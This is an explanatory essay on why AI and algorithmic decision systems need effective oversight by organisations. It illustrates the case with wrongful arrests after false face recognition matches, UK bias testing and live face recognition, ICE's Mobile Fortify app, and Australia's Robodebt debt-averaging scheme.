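# Harm from AI systems that nobody effectively oversees, and the case for oversight by organisations

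## What oversight means, and the argument for placing it on organisations

Oversight of an AI system means watching how it behaves, judging whether that behaviour is acceptable, and correcting or stopping it when it is not. An AI system here means software that produces predictions, scores, decisions or actions. Such software now helps decide who gets a job interview, a loan, a welfare payment or a visit from the police. *Algorithmic Decision Making* (2026), from the US digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists landlords, employers, courts, government agencies, insurers, police and social media platforms among the users of these systems. Many of these bodies buy their software from someone else, so two kinds of organisation matter: the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for people.

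Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge its success by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe. Oversight has to be deliberate because a hospital cannot rely on a nurse happening to notice a wrong dose. Somebody has to assign the job, train people for it and give them a position in the organisation that lets them do it.

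### Three levels

"Oversight" refers to three kinds of work that have little in common from day to day. In case-level review, often called a "human in the loop", a person checks or approves individual outputs. Organisational oversight covers the duties, roles and controls that a company or agency uses to govern a system, from the decision to acquire it to the decision to retire it. External oversight is done by people outside the organisation.

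| Level | Who acts | When | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-level review | The clerk, doctor, officer or user who sees the output | Before one output takes effect, or soon after | That output |
| Organisational oversight | Managers, engineers, safety and compliance staff | Before launch, then continuously or at set intervals | The system, the rules for using it, the staffing around it, and whether it runs at all |
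| External oversight | Auditors, regulators, courts, legislatures, the press | Sometimes before launch, often after complaints or harm | What the organisation may do, and what it must disclose or pay |

The press is a borderline member of the last group because a newspaper cannot order anyone to switch a system off, though its reporting can influence people who have that authority.

Gaube and colleagues give a hospital example. An AI tool marks possible bleeding on head scans, and a radiologist who disagrees with a result corrects that patient's report. A clinical safety officer looks at results across many patients and may find a pattern of false alarms that no single scan would reveal. A governance committee can then restrict the tool to certain groups of patients, or the clinical lead can suspend it and report the fault to the vendor, but the radiologist has no power to do either.

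Each level of oversight has a weakness. Approving every decision is the strongest form of control and the slowest, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and it turns into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises. Reviewing overall performance can handle that volume but reveals individual harms late. With generative AI, which produces content such as text or images, customers often have to review individual outputs themselves. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that commercial chatbot providers warn of mistakes and advise users to check the answers.

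People also disagree about whether approving outputs counts as oversight at all. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a gate, a person whose approval the process must wait for, from a switch, a person outside the process who can veto or change outputs that otherwise flow by default. It reserves the word "overseer" for switches with the preparation and position to reduce risk. On this account, someone who clicks "approve" on everything is a component of the process. This strict reading would disqualify much of what agencies and companies now call oversight.

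### Monitoring, control and accountability

Watching a system without the power to act on what one sees is monitoring rather than oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) does not count mere observers as effective overseers, nor people who have only "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. In 2020, for example, Britain's exam regulator, Ofqual, set school-leavers' grades with an algorithm based on schools' past results, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power over how Ofqual applied the algorithm, according to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025).

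Part of the confusion comes from the loop metaphor. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) observes that a colleague who keeps you "in the loop" gives you information and normally expects nothing back. An engineer's control loop, by contrast, returns an instruction to the machine.

Technical control is a limit built into the machinery, such as a maximum dose on an infusion pump. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) treat control as operating before or during use to prevent failures, whereas oversight often detects failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to prevent the next one. Built-in limits are the only option for machinery as fast as a car's fuel injection, because no person could react in time. But limits depend on assumptions about how the machinery will be used, and that use can change. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car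 that pulls over and waits for instructions when something goes wrong. The design assumes that someone is there to notice, which is no longer true once the operator uses the car for deliveries with nobody inside. Oversight is needed to detect that the assumption has failed, and the people responsible for it need some means of control to act.

Accountability after the event determines who must explain, apologise or pay, and it can begin even if nobody was watching at the time. A court holds someone to account when it awards damages for last year's error, but exercises external oversight when it orders an agency to switch the system off. The two overlap. Manheim and Homewood class liability, appeals and accident reporting as "passive" oversight, partly because the prospect of them can make managers more careful. For the person harmed, though, a great deal depends on whether anyone can undo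 the damage. Nobody can undo a night in a cell, for example, whereas a bank can often reverse a fraudulent payment.

### Two ways for a system to go unoverseen

An AI system lacks effective oversight when nobody has the job of checking it. It also lacks effective oversight when the oversight is nominal, meaning that the people assigned to check the system don't have the time, information, skill or authority to change an outcome. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) calls this second case "fictional human oversight". The paper's test is whether the institution can still slow, challenge and, if necessary, stop the system, and having a person somewhere in the workflow is not enough to meet it.

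Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions for effective oversight. Overseers need the power to make a difference, enough knowledge to see when and how to use it, enough self-control to pay attention and follow through, and the intention to reduce risk. If any one of these is missing, the oversight is nominal. Ofqual's advisers lacked power. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories to determine how much help they got. Advisers had the formal authority to override it, but by the EDPS's account they had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Self-control fails when the work is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Sterz and colleagues give the hypothetical example of someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles.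 Intentions fail when the employer rewards something other than reducing risk, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, where targets favoured the number of debt notices over their accuracy.

Nominal oversight is hard to recognise from outside. Kasneci and Kasneci note that if reviewers approve nearly everything, the system may be very good or the review may be a formality. The EU's AI Act tries to require real oversight. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the overseer of a "high-risk" system, a category that includes uses in hiring, credit and education, must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output and stop it safely. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) calls this a capability standard, and adds that a regulator can verify the capability no better than a client can. For most high-risk uses, an amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2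 December 2027.

Other laws give organisations a reason to keep oversight nominal. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and Baum and Laux argue that a perfunctory human check can satisfy its wording. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act attaches its safeguards to decisions that lack "meaningful human involvement" but doesn't make clear what that means. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that the formal presence of a person may be enough to avoid those safeguards. Wilson and colleagues use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for the wider habit of using the phrase "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. Austria's public employment service praised its job-seeker algorithm for objectivity and precision, then responded to public concern by describing it as a mere "second opinion"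 that a person reviews. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, uses the episode to show how an agency can promote an algorithm's benefits while citing human review to deflect concerns about it.

### Fixed rules and civil liberties

Some of the best-documented harm came from software that used no machine learning. Robodebt, for example, compared tax records with the income that people had reported to the welfare agency. The EDPS rightly includes such fixed-rule systems in its discussion of automated decisions, because a person who receives a false debt notice needs someone to have checked the method, whether it was a trained model or simple arithmetic. However, even experts struggle to follow the internal logic of a large trained model, whereas anyone with access and authority can read a fixed rule. A fixed-rule disaster is therefore clear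 evidence about oversight, because nobody can claim that the system was too opaque to understand, but it is weaker evidence about the particular dangers of AI.

Many of the harms are to civil liberties, the protections people have against the state and other powerful bodies. A false face match can lead to an arbitrary arrest. Cameras that identify people in a crowd can affect privacy and freedom of assembly, and automated moderation on a social media platform can affect freedom of speech. A system that makes more errors for one group than for another treats people unequally.

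Due process is at stake in nearly all of these uses. It is the right to be told of a decision and the reasons for it, and to contest it before someone who can change it. Green notes that people subject to automated decisions often receive no notice and have no real chance to inspect or challenge them. These people can hardly correct errors themselves, so someone else has to check the decisions.

### The argument in four claims

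Green, the EDPS, and Kasneci and Kasneci all conclude, in some form, that both institutions and the person at the screen should be responsible for this checking. The full argument has four claims, and each could be wrong even if the others are right.

The first is that systems without effective oversight do serious damage to liberties, bodies and property. The damage includes wrongful arrests and false debts, deaths on roads and in hospitals, and trading losses large enough to threaten a company. Documented cases can show that such things happen, but not how often. The main reason for doubt is that a flawed system may still do less harm than the people it replaced. Green, a critic of these systems, cites evidence that algorithms can make policy-relevant predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants.

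Second, someone with the duty to look could have found and stopped much of the damage. This is a claim about what would have happened, and hindsight can make it seem stronger than it is. A case supports it only if the warning signs existed at the time, a person with the job of looking would have come across them, and acting on them would have prevented the harm. Manheim and Homewood raise the most serious difficulty, which is that reviewers who don't understand a type of failure well enough to recognise it will miss it however often they look, and advanced systems may fail in ways that nobody has foreseen.

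The third claim is that reviewing individual outputs is not enough by itself. Much of the support comes from experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. Some problems, however, would remain even if the reviewer were perfectly alert. Unequal error rates show up across thousands of decisions and may be invisible in any one of them. A reviewer who does spot a bad rule can usually correct only the case at hand, while the rule keeps causing errors in other cases. Yet Sterz and colleagues find the research mixed, with examples of operators who did catch the machine's errors, so the problem may be badly designed review rather than review itself.

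Finally, the organisation that builds or uses the system has the knowledge and power to meet the need, and should be answerable for doing so. The developer knows how it built and tested the software. The deployer knows whom the software affects, receives the complaints and sets the reviewers' workload. Green argues that harmful errors typically stem from the system's design and the political goals behind it, that frontline staff have little say over these, and that rules relying on those staff shift the blame onto them. *Article 26* of the AI Act already obliges deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

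However, the same organisation does not always have both knowledge and power. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download generally has no oversight of what others do with it, and a deployer may be unable to examine the software it bought. "Answerable" also means answerable to outsiders, since an organisation that answers only to itself is not answerable in any useful sense. The most serious doubt concerns motive, because firms have reasons to hide their failures or not to look hard for them. Manheim and Homewood warn that without outside review, a claim of oversight is indistinguishable from "safety-washing", a show of safety without substance.

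## Face recognition by police and immigration officers: wrongful arrest and identification in public

Wrongful arrests after false face matches are some of the best evidence that weak oversight damages liberties, because the lawsuits that follow often reveal what the police knew and when. The arrests also show how easily a person who is supposed to check a computer's suggestion can end up confirming it when it is wrong.

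### How a face search works

Police run a "one-to-many" search to identify an unknown person from a picture. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US rights group, describes the steps in its *First Amended Complaint* (2026), part of a lawsuit for Robert Dillon, a Florida crab fisherman whom police arrested after a false match. An operator uploads the picture, called the probe image, which is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features. It compares this template with the template of each photograph in a database and gives each pair a similarity score. The operator gets back a candidate list of the closest faces, which can contain dozens or hundreds of people.

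The score measures how close two templates are. Some products give it as a number from zero to 1,000 and others as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for a probability. A "93 per cent match" does not mean a 93 per cent chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many photographs the software searched, whether the culprit is among them and how clear the probe image was.

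Suppose the software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons, and police search ten million photographs. They should expect about ten innocent candidates. If the culprit has no photograph in the database, everyone on the list is innocent, however high the scores. If the culprit is there and the software finds him, the list has about eleven names, and a name picked at random has about a one in eleven chance of being his. With a sharp picture, the culprit will usually score higher than the lookalikes, so the top name deserves more weight than the others. The culprit's advantage is smaller when the picture is dark or taken at an angle. Florida's police database, FACES, held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. A search of it at the same error rate would produce about 38 innocent candidates.

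Even a correct match only establishes who is in the picture. Police still have to show that this person committed the crime.

### The arrest of Robert Dillon

On 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The following account of the police investigation comes from Dillon's complaint, not a court's findings. An officer photographed the restaurant's security footage on a computer screen. Dillon's lawyers believe these photographs, in which the man's face is turned and partly in shadow, were used as the probe image. In December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, a separate agency, ran the face recognition search and emailed the result to the investigating officer, who recorded it as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The lawyers believe the sergeant did not mention how many other candidates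 the search returned or what they scored, and they found no sign that the investigator asked.

Dillon lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away. By mid-January 2024, the ACLU alleges, the investigator had several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had called the suspect a "regular customer". Dillon had said on the phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Licence-plate readers had not recorded either of his vehicles in the county around the day of the crime. The investigator allegedly left all of this out of his arrest warrant application.

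The plate search is weak evidence by itself, because cameras miss some cars and people sometimes drive borrowed ones. The manager's remark is much stronger evidence, because hardly anyone regularly eats at a fast-food restaurant five hours from home.

The application did mention that the manager had picked Dillon out of six photographs. She wrote that she was "100%" sure. Nobody in Jacksonville Beach showed the photographs to the girl. The manager's choice was not independent confirmation, because the software had already searched a huge collection for faces resembling the man in the footage. Police normally fill the rest of a photo lineup with people who look like their suspect. An innocent suspect found by the software will probably resemble the real culprit more closely than the others do, so an honest witness will tend to choose him. The ACLU (2024) had already made this argument in a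 brief supporting Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested when she was eight months pregnant.

A judge signed the warrant on 1 August 2024, and a deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail. He borrowed $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges nearly two months later. They did so after Dillon sent them text messages indicating that he had worked a normal day on the date of the crime, according to a local news report cited in Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*.

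The police could have asked for those messages in December 2023, when Dillon offered by phone to cooperate. A supervisor who compared the manager's statement with Dillon's address would have had good reason to insist that they ask. Dillon's lawyers allege that no supervisor reviewed the warrant application, and they believe the department had no procedure requiring a review. The investigator had the contradictory evidence seven months before the arrest, and a supervisor could have seen the problem without understanding the software.

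### How many people, and how it happened to them

In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU named fourteen people whom US police had wrongly arrested after relying on false face matches. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026) put the total at fifteen, across ten states, by 10 June. The fifteenth was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, whom the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had arrested over a car theft. He spent nearly three months in jail and lost his job, his home and custody of his children before prosecutors dropped the charges. Alain Vizcay Osorio, arrested in Kentucky over a fraudulent cheque, is on neither ACLU list and would bring the total to sixteen.

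Sixteen is a minimum, because cases can take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, in June 2021, and her case became public only in April 2026. A bank investigator had sent a security image of a fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. The investigator gave the name to police in one Maryland county without telling them who had run the search or how. The investigator told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Williams spent six months in jail. The detectives had not checked whether she was in Maryland when the crimes took place. According to Yu and Wessler, they also hid their reliance on face recognition from the court, and defendants cannot challenge a search they never learn about.

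An error rate cannot be calculated from the known cases, because there is no national count of searches or of the correct arrests that resulted. The failures in these cases were similar, however. Yu and Wessler trace at least seven arrests to lineups built around a false match. In others, an officer only compared two pictures and thought they looked alike. Police overlooked plain physical differences. Trevis Williams, arrested in New York, was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

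Wrongful arrests also happen without software, and mistaken witnesses are an old problem. But face recognition can find a convincing lookalike among millions of strangers, including people who live nowhere near the crime.

### Suing the officer, suing the department

On 6 November 2026 a federal judge, S. Chad Meredith, refused to dismiss Osorio's suit against the detective who arrested him. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as writing that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also ruled that the detective does not, at this stage, have qualified immunity, which shields US officials from many damages claims. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided the facts. Osorio says the department already had a policy that treated a face match as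 a lead that could not establish identity.

A suit against one detective does little to change a department. US law makes it hard to win a suit against the city, because a city is not liable merely for employing an officer who violated someone's rights. The plaintiff has to show that the city's own policy, custom or lack of training caused the violation.

Jason Killinger is trying to do that in Reno, Nevada. In September 2023 a casino's face recognition system matched Killinger, a long-haul UPS driver, to another man. *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability over Mistake AI Based Casino*, from Our Town Reno, quotes the officer at the scene as saying, "it says it's a 100% match". Killinger had a driving licence in his own name, but the officer reasoned that the two men were one person, "just two different IDs with two different names", and treated the licence as evidence of a second offence.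 A federal judge, Miranda Du, has since allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reports that the ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, took up his case in September 2026. By October the city's liability depended on how it trained its officers, according to the title of *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

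Detroit has gone furthest in changing its rules. Its police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a false face recognition match and a lineup, and held him for about thirty hours. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) quotes James Craig, the city's police chief at the time of the arrest, as estimating that, if police used the software alone to identify someone, "96 percent of the time it would misidentify".

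Williams and the city settled in 2024. Detroit officers may no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup. They also may not put a person in a lineup because of a face match unless independent evidence links that person to the crime. The city agreed to train its officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police had used face recognition to get a warrant. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement for four years. Indiana has since passed a law that sets a similar limit on warrants.

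There is little evidence yet of what the rules have achieved. Three of the people on the ACLU's list were arrested in Detroit, in 2019, 2020 and 2023, and none after the settlement. That is encouraging, but three arrests in five years is so few that the lack of later ones may be chance. There may also be later arrests that are not yet public, since Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to become known.

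### Error rates by ethnic group

Most of the people on the ACLU's list are Black. The list is too short to show whether this is due to bias in the software or to other causes, such as which people police suspect and whose photographs they hold. Controlled tests are better evidence of whether the software is biased.

In December 2025 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, published tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs on the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, searched for people who were not in the database and counted how often the software returned a false candidate. At one of the settings it tested, the rates were as follows.

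| Person searched for | Searches that returned a false candidate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

On these figures, when the person being searched for is not in the database, the search is more than a hundred times as likely to cast suspicion on somebody innocent if that person is Black than if they are white. The gap is largest for Black women, and an average for all Black people would hide this. An officer is supposed to examine the result before anyone is arrested.

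The rates depend on the threshold, the lowest score at which the software will offer a candidate. A higher threshold produces fewer false candidates but misses more culprits. The *Guardian* reported that police leaders learned of the bias in 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, then reversed the decision after forces complained that they were losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent. Police leaders knew about the bias when they returned to the lower threshold, which made it worse. The Home Office said that it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no significant bias in testing.

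Bias of this size is avoidable. Most algorithms have shown some bias in tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Biometric Update notes that the highest-ranked ones now show very small differences between groups. A police force can therefore buy a fairer system if somebody has the job of checking for bias.

### Live face recognition in Britain

Live face recognition scans people whom nobody suspects of anything. Police draw up a watchlist and set up cameras in a public place. The software compares every passing face with the list and alerts officers when the similarity score exceeds a set threshold. The officers then decide whether to stop the person.

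Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner in Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police over face recognition cameras that he said had scanned him twice, once on a shopping street in 2017 and once at a protest outside an arms fair in 2018. In August 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that the force had acted unlawfully. Its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, and its data protection assessment was deficient. The force had also failed to take reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept its training data confidential for commercial reasons, but the judges held that this did not relieve the force of its duty to check.

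The judges did not accept that the cameras were a disproportionate intrusion. They considered the effect on Bridges negligible, and held that it carried no more weight because the cameras had scanned many other people too. Police could therefore continue once they had better rules. People still disagree about whether the rules are now good enough. In February 2024 the cameras of London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) wrongly flagged Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works against knife crime. By his account, officers held him for almost half an hour and asked for his fingerprints, although he had shown them identity documents. Thompson and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, took the Met to the High Court, arguing that its policy still gives officers too much freedom to choose where the cameras go.

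Police defend face recognition by pointing to the arrests it helps them make. The Metropolitan Police report that their cameras scanned more than 3 million faces in the year to September 2025, contributed to 962 arrests and produced ten false alerts. In January 2025 the cameras identified a registered sex offender who was walking with a six-year-old girl in breach of a court order, and a court later jailed him. An officer who had memorised a few faces at the start of a shift would be very unlikely to have stopped him.

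These error rates are much lower than the American cases would suggest, because a watchlist contains thousands of faces, while a database search may cover tens of millions, and because the person is present and can show who they are. However, eight of the ten false alerts involved Black people. Ten alerts are too few to establish a bias, but the imbalance justifies further testing. It is also unclear how many of the 962 people officers would have found anyway, and the Met scanned more than 3,000 faces for every arrest.

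British police are expanding their use of face recognition. Crow's Nest's *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), an issue of a daily newsletter on surveillance, lists two developments from November 2026: Merseyside Police will use live face recognition in Liverpool with Home Office money, and the Metropolitan Police has begun a trial that gives 100 officers face recognition on their phones.

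### Mobile Fortify

In 2025, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and Customs and Border Protection began using a face recognition phone app called Mobile Fortify. An officer points the phone at someone's face, and the app searches government collections of about 200 million images. It can show the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration status, and whether a judge has ordered their deportation. According to a government document obtained by 404 Media, the news site that revealed the app, people cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for fifteen years, even those of US citizens. ICE started using the app before it had finished the required impact assessment.

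American police departments at least tell their officers that a match is only a lead, but ICE appears to have taken the opposite position. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said that ICE officials had described an apparent match as a "definitive" determination of a person's status, and had told the committee that an officer could ignore evidence of citizenship such as a birth certificate. If his account is correct, ICE allowed its officers to disregard documents that could show a match was wrong.

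In an Oregon lawsuit over immigration arrests without warrants, an officer testified that the face recognition app Mobile Fortify had given two different names for the same detained woman. Her lawyers said that neither was hers. An immigration officer in the street has much less time than a detective to check a match, and normally no prosecutor or judge reviews it before the officer detains someone. In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, over its conduct in the state. They alleged that officers had used the app more than 100,000 times and asked the court to stop this use in the state.

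### When the match is correct

A perfectly accurate algorithm would not have misidentified Dillon, but it would make other harms worse. People go to clinics, places of worship, union meetings and demonstrations expecting that most of those around them won't know who they are. A police officer can recognise a few faces in a crowd unaided, but software lets one officer identify everybody, at almost no cost, and keep a record. People who worry about phone tracking can leave their phones at home, but hiding their faces in public is much harder.

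Someone who expects the police to record their presence at a protest may decide to stay away. This loss to free speech and assembly is hard to measure because it occurs before any camera has scanned anyone. Some evidence suggests the worry is realistic. Biometric Update, citing the magazine *Wired*, reports that police have used Florida's FACES system to try to identify peaceful protesters, and that nobody audits the system for misuse. In Minnesota, Nicole Cleland was following immigration agents' vehicles as an observer in January 2026 when, according to her sworn statement, an agent addressed her by name and told her he had facial recognition. She stated that the government withdrew her trusted-traveller status three days later. She could not prove the two events were connected, but other observers who heard her story would have had reason to be more careful.

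Defenders of the technology answer that nobody can expect to go unseen in a public street, and that British police delete the data of passers-by who don't match. Deletion is a safeguard, and the judges in the Bridges case gave it weight. But it protects people only as long as the police keep doing it, and someone walking past a camera has no way to check. Accuracy tests cannot settle the matter either, because the harm comes from an organisation's decisions about whom to put on the list, where to place the cameras and how long to keep the records.

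### The algorithm, the officer or the rules

In the American cases, the algorithm mostly worked as designed, finding similar faces. Better software and pictures would produce fewer false candidates, but no search can find a culprit who isn't in the database. Biometric Update, a trade publication, mostly blames the police for failing to follow accepted practice.

Individual officers clearly made bad decisions. If the allegations in Florida are true, the investigator withheld facts he knew, and no policy works well against an officer who does that. But one person's carelessness cannot explain why police in so many departments made nearly the same mistake over seven years. Dillon was arrested four years after national newspapers reported Robert Williams's arrest.

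Jacksonville Beach had a written policy, in force since April 2022, that treated face search results as "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own determination of identity. It did not specify what evidence would be enough, mention the problem with lineups, set a standard for pictures, or make a supervisor or anyone else responsible for checking officers' work. The ACLU argues that an officer could reasonably read the policy as permission to do what the investigator did, which was to run a lineup and treat the result as the department's own determination.

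The sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, said he would "probably kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face match as grounds for arrest. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates the database, said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely on it. Dillon's original suit, the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026), named the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant, but the amended version did not. The Jacksonville Beach police said that whether to proceed with a warrant was solely the prosecutors' decision, but the prosecutors and the judge had only the information the investigator had chosen to write down.

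Detroit's rule is better because it is specific enough for a supervisor or prosecutor to check. They can send back an application that contains only a face match and a lineup. More than twenty US jurisdictions have banned police from using face recognition at all. The Dillon case suggests that, in the rest, whoever approves the application should also be required to see the whole file, including the evidence that points to somebody else.

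## Welfare agencies that accused people by computer

When a welfare agency automates its accusations, one bad rule can affect tens or hundreds of thousands of people before anybody withdraws it, whereas a false face match harms one person at a time. Agencies in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan automated accusations in the 2010s, and many of the people they pursued owed nothing.

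### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Department of Human Services ran a fixed-rule scheme, popularly known as Robodebt, from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits. The fullest account is the July 2023 report of a Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight. Claimants reported their earnings to the department, while the tax office held totals from employers, often for a whole year. The software compared the two and prompted claimants to explain any difference online. If they didn't answer, or agreed that the employer's total was right, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights the employer had listed, a method called income averaging, and recalculated the benefit.

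Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, loses the job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The tax office records a total of A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the person appears to have earned A$1,000 a fortnight while claiming benefits and reporting no income.

Suppose, for example, the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) A fortnightly income of A$1,000 would cut the benefit by A$450. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated overpayment would be A$5,850, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty of A$585. The person actually owes nothing, because they reported every dollar correctly.

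Averaging income is reliable only for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year seldom have. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, notes that the government already held data showing claimants' incomes fluctuated.

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years before Robodebt, and had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. Officers examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They contacted the claimant and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. From September 2016 the new system sent 20,000 notices a week. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so the department could have predicted that it would decide most cases by averaging. By late January 2017 it had decided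 76 per cent of them that way, affecting 99,404 people.

### The cost

Carney counts 794,000 false or legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Some of those people had been overpaid, but averaging could not show which ones. In 2020 the government dropped its claim to A$1.75 billion, including A$746 million it had already collected from about 381,000 people and had to refund. It had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

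On top of the refunds, a class action led to compensation payments of about A$112 million in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, after the Royal Commission had uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account. The Federal Court approved a further A$475 million on 23 June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The Australian broadcaster SBS reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. Including legal and administrative costs, the refunds, cancelled debts and compensation total about A$2.4 billion.

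The harm went beyond money. People received demands for thousands of dollars at Christmas, and news reports linked the scheme to several suicides.

### Notice, reasons, proof and appeal

Every part of due process failed under Robodebt. The department often wrote to addresses or online accounts that former claimants no longer used, and some people first heard of their debt from a debt collector. Those who did receive a debt notice could not work out how the department had calculated the figure, because the notice did not explain it. Staff had left the compliance division's telephone number off the initial letters so that people would have to respond online. Some logged on and confirmed their correct annual earnings, but nobody warned them that the software would average the figure and use it against them.

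The scheme also moved the burden of proof from the department to the claimant. To disprove a debt, people might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some of their employers had gone out of business. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) concludes that many people had no practical way to contest a debt. The 10 per cent penalty was even harder to justify, because it required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, which an average could not provide.

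Claimants could appeal to a tribunal for free, but Carney calculates that only about 400 wrong debts, or one in 2,000, got that far. Claimants had to go through an internal review first, and they had to challenge a calculation they had never seen. When tribunal members ruled that averaging could not prove a debt, the department recalculated the appellant's debt and otherwise ignored the ruling. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

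### Who knew, and when

The Department of Human Services designed and ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for the policy and law behind it. Lawyers repeatedly warned the departments.

| When | The warning | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers doubted that averaging was consistent with the legislation | Human Services told ministers in February 2015 that the law would have to change |
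| Early 2015 | Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, agreed to work on the necessary changes | By 3 March a draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no new law was needed, and did not mention averaging |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | The press and the country's main welfare charity network reported false debts | Ministers defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice stated that averaging was not permissible | Social Services never had the advice completed or acted on it |
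| March 2019 | Government lawyers advised that averaging could not establish a claimant's debt | Human Services recalculated that debt to zero, hoping to end the court case, and sought another opinion |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached the same conclusion | The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November |

The Commission did not believe anyone closely involved could have thought in March 2015 that the scheme no longer needed new legislation. The promised savings and the number of planned reviews had barely changed since the earlier version. New legislation would have rewritten, years afterwards, the rules under which people had received their benefits, and the Commission thought it would certainly have met opposition.

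The Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in early 2017. Social Services supplied a new legal opinion that allowed averaging "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. It withheld the contrary advice from 2014 until the Ombudsman pressed for it. It then explained the contradiction by saying, untruthfully, that the process had changed since then. The Ombudsman decided not to question the scheme's legality, and reported in April 2017 that the scheme produced accurate debts from the available information. Ministers and officials then cited this report whenever anyone challenged them.

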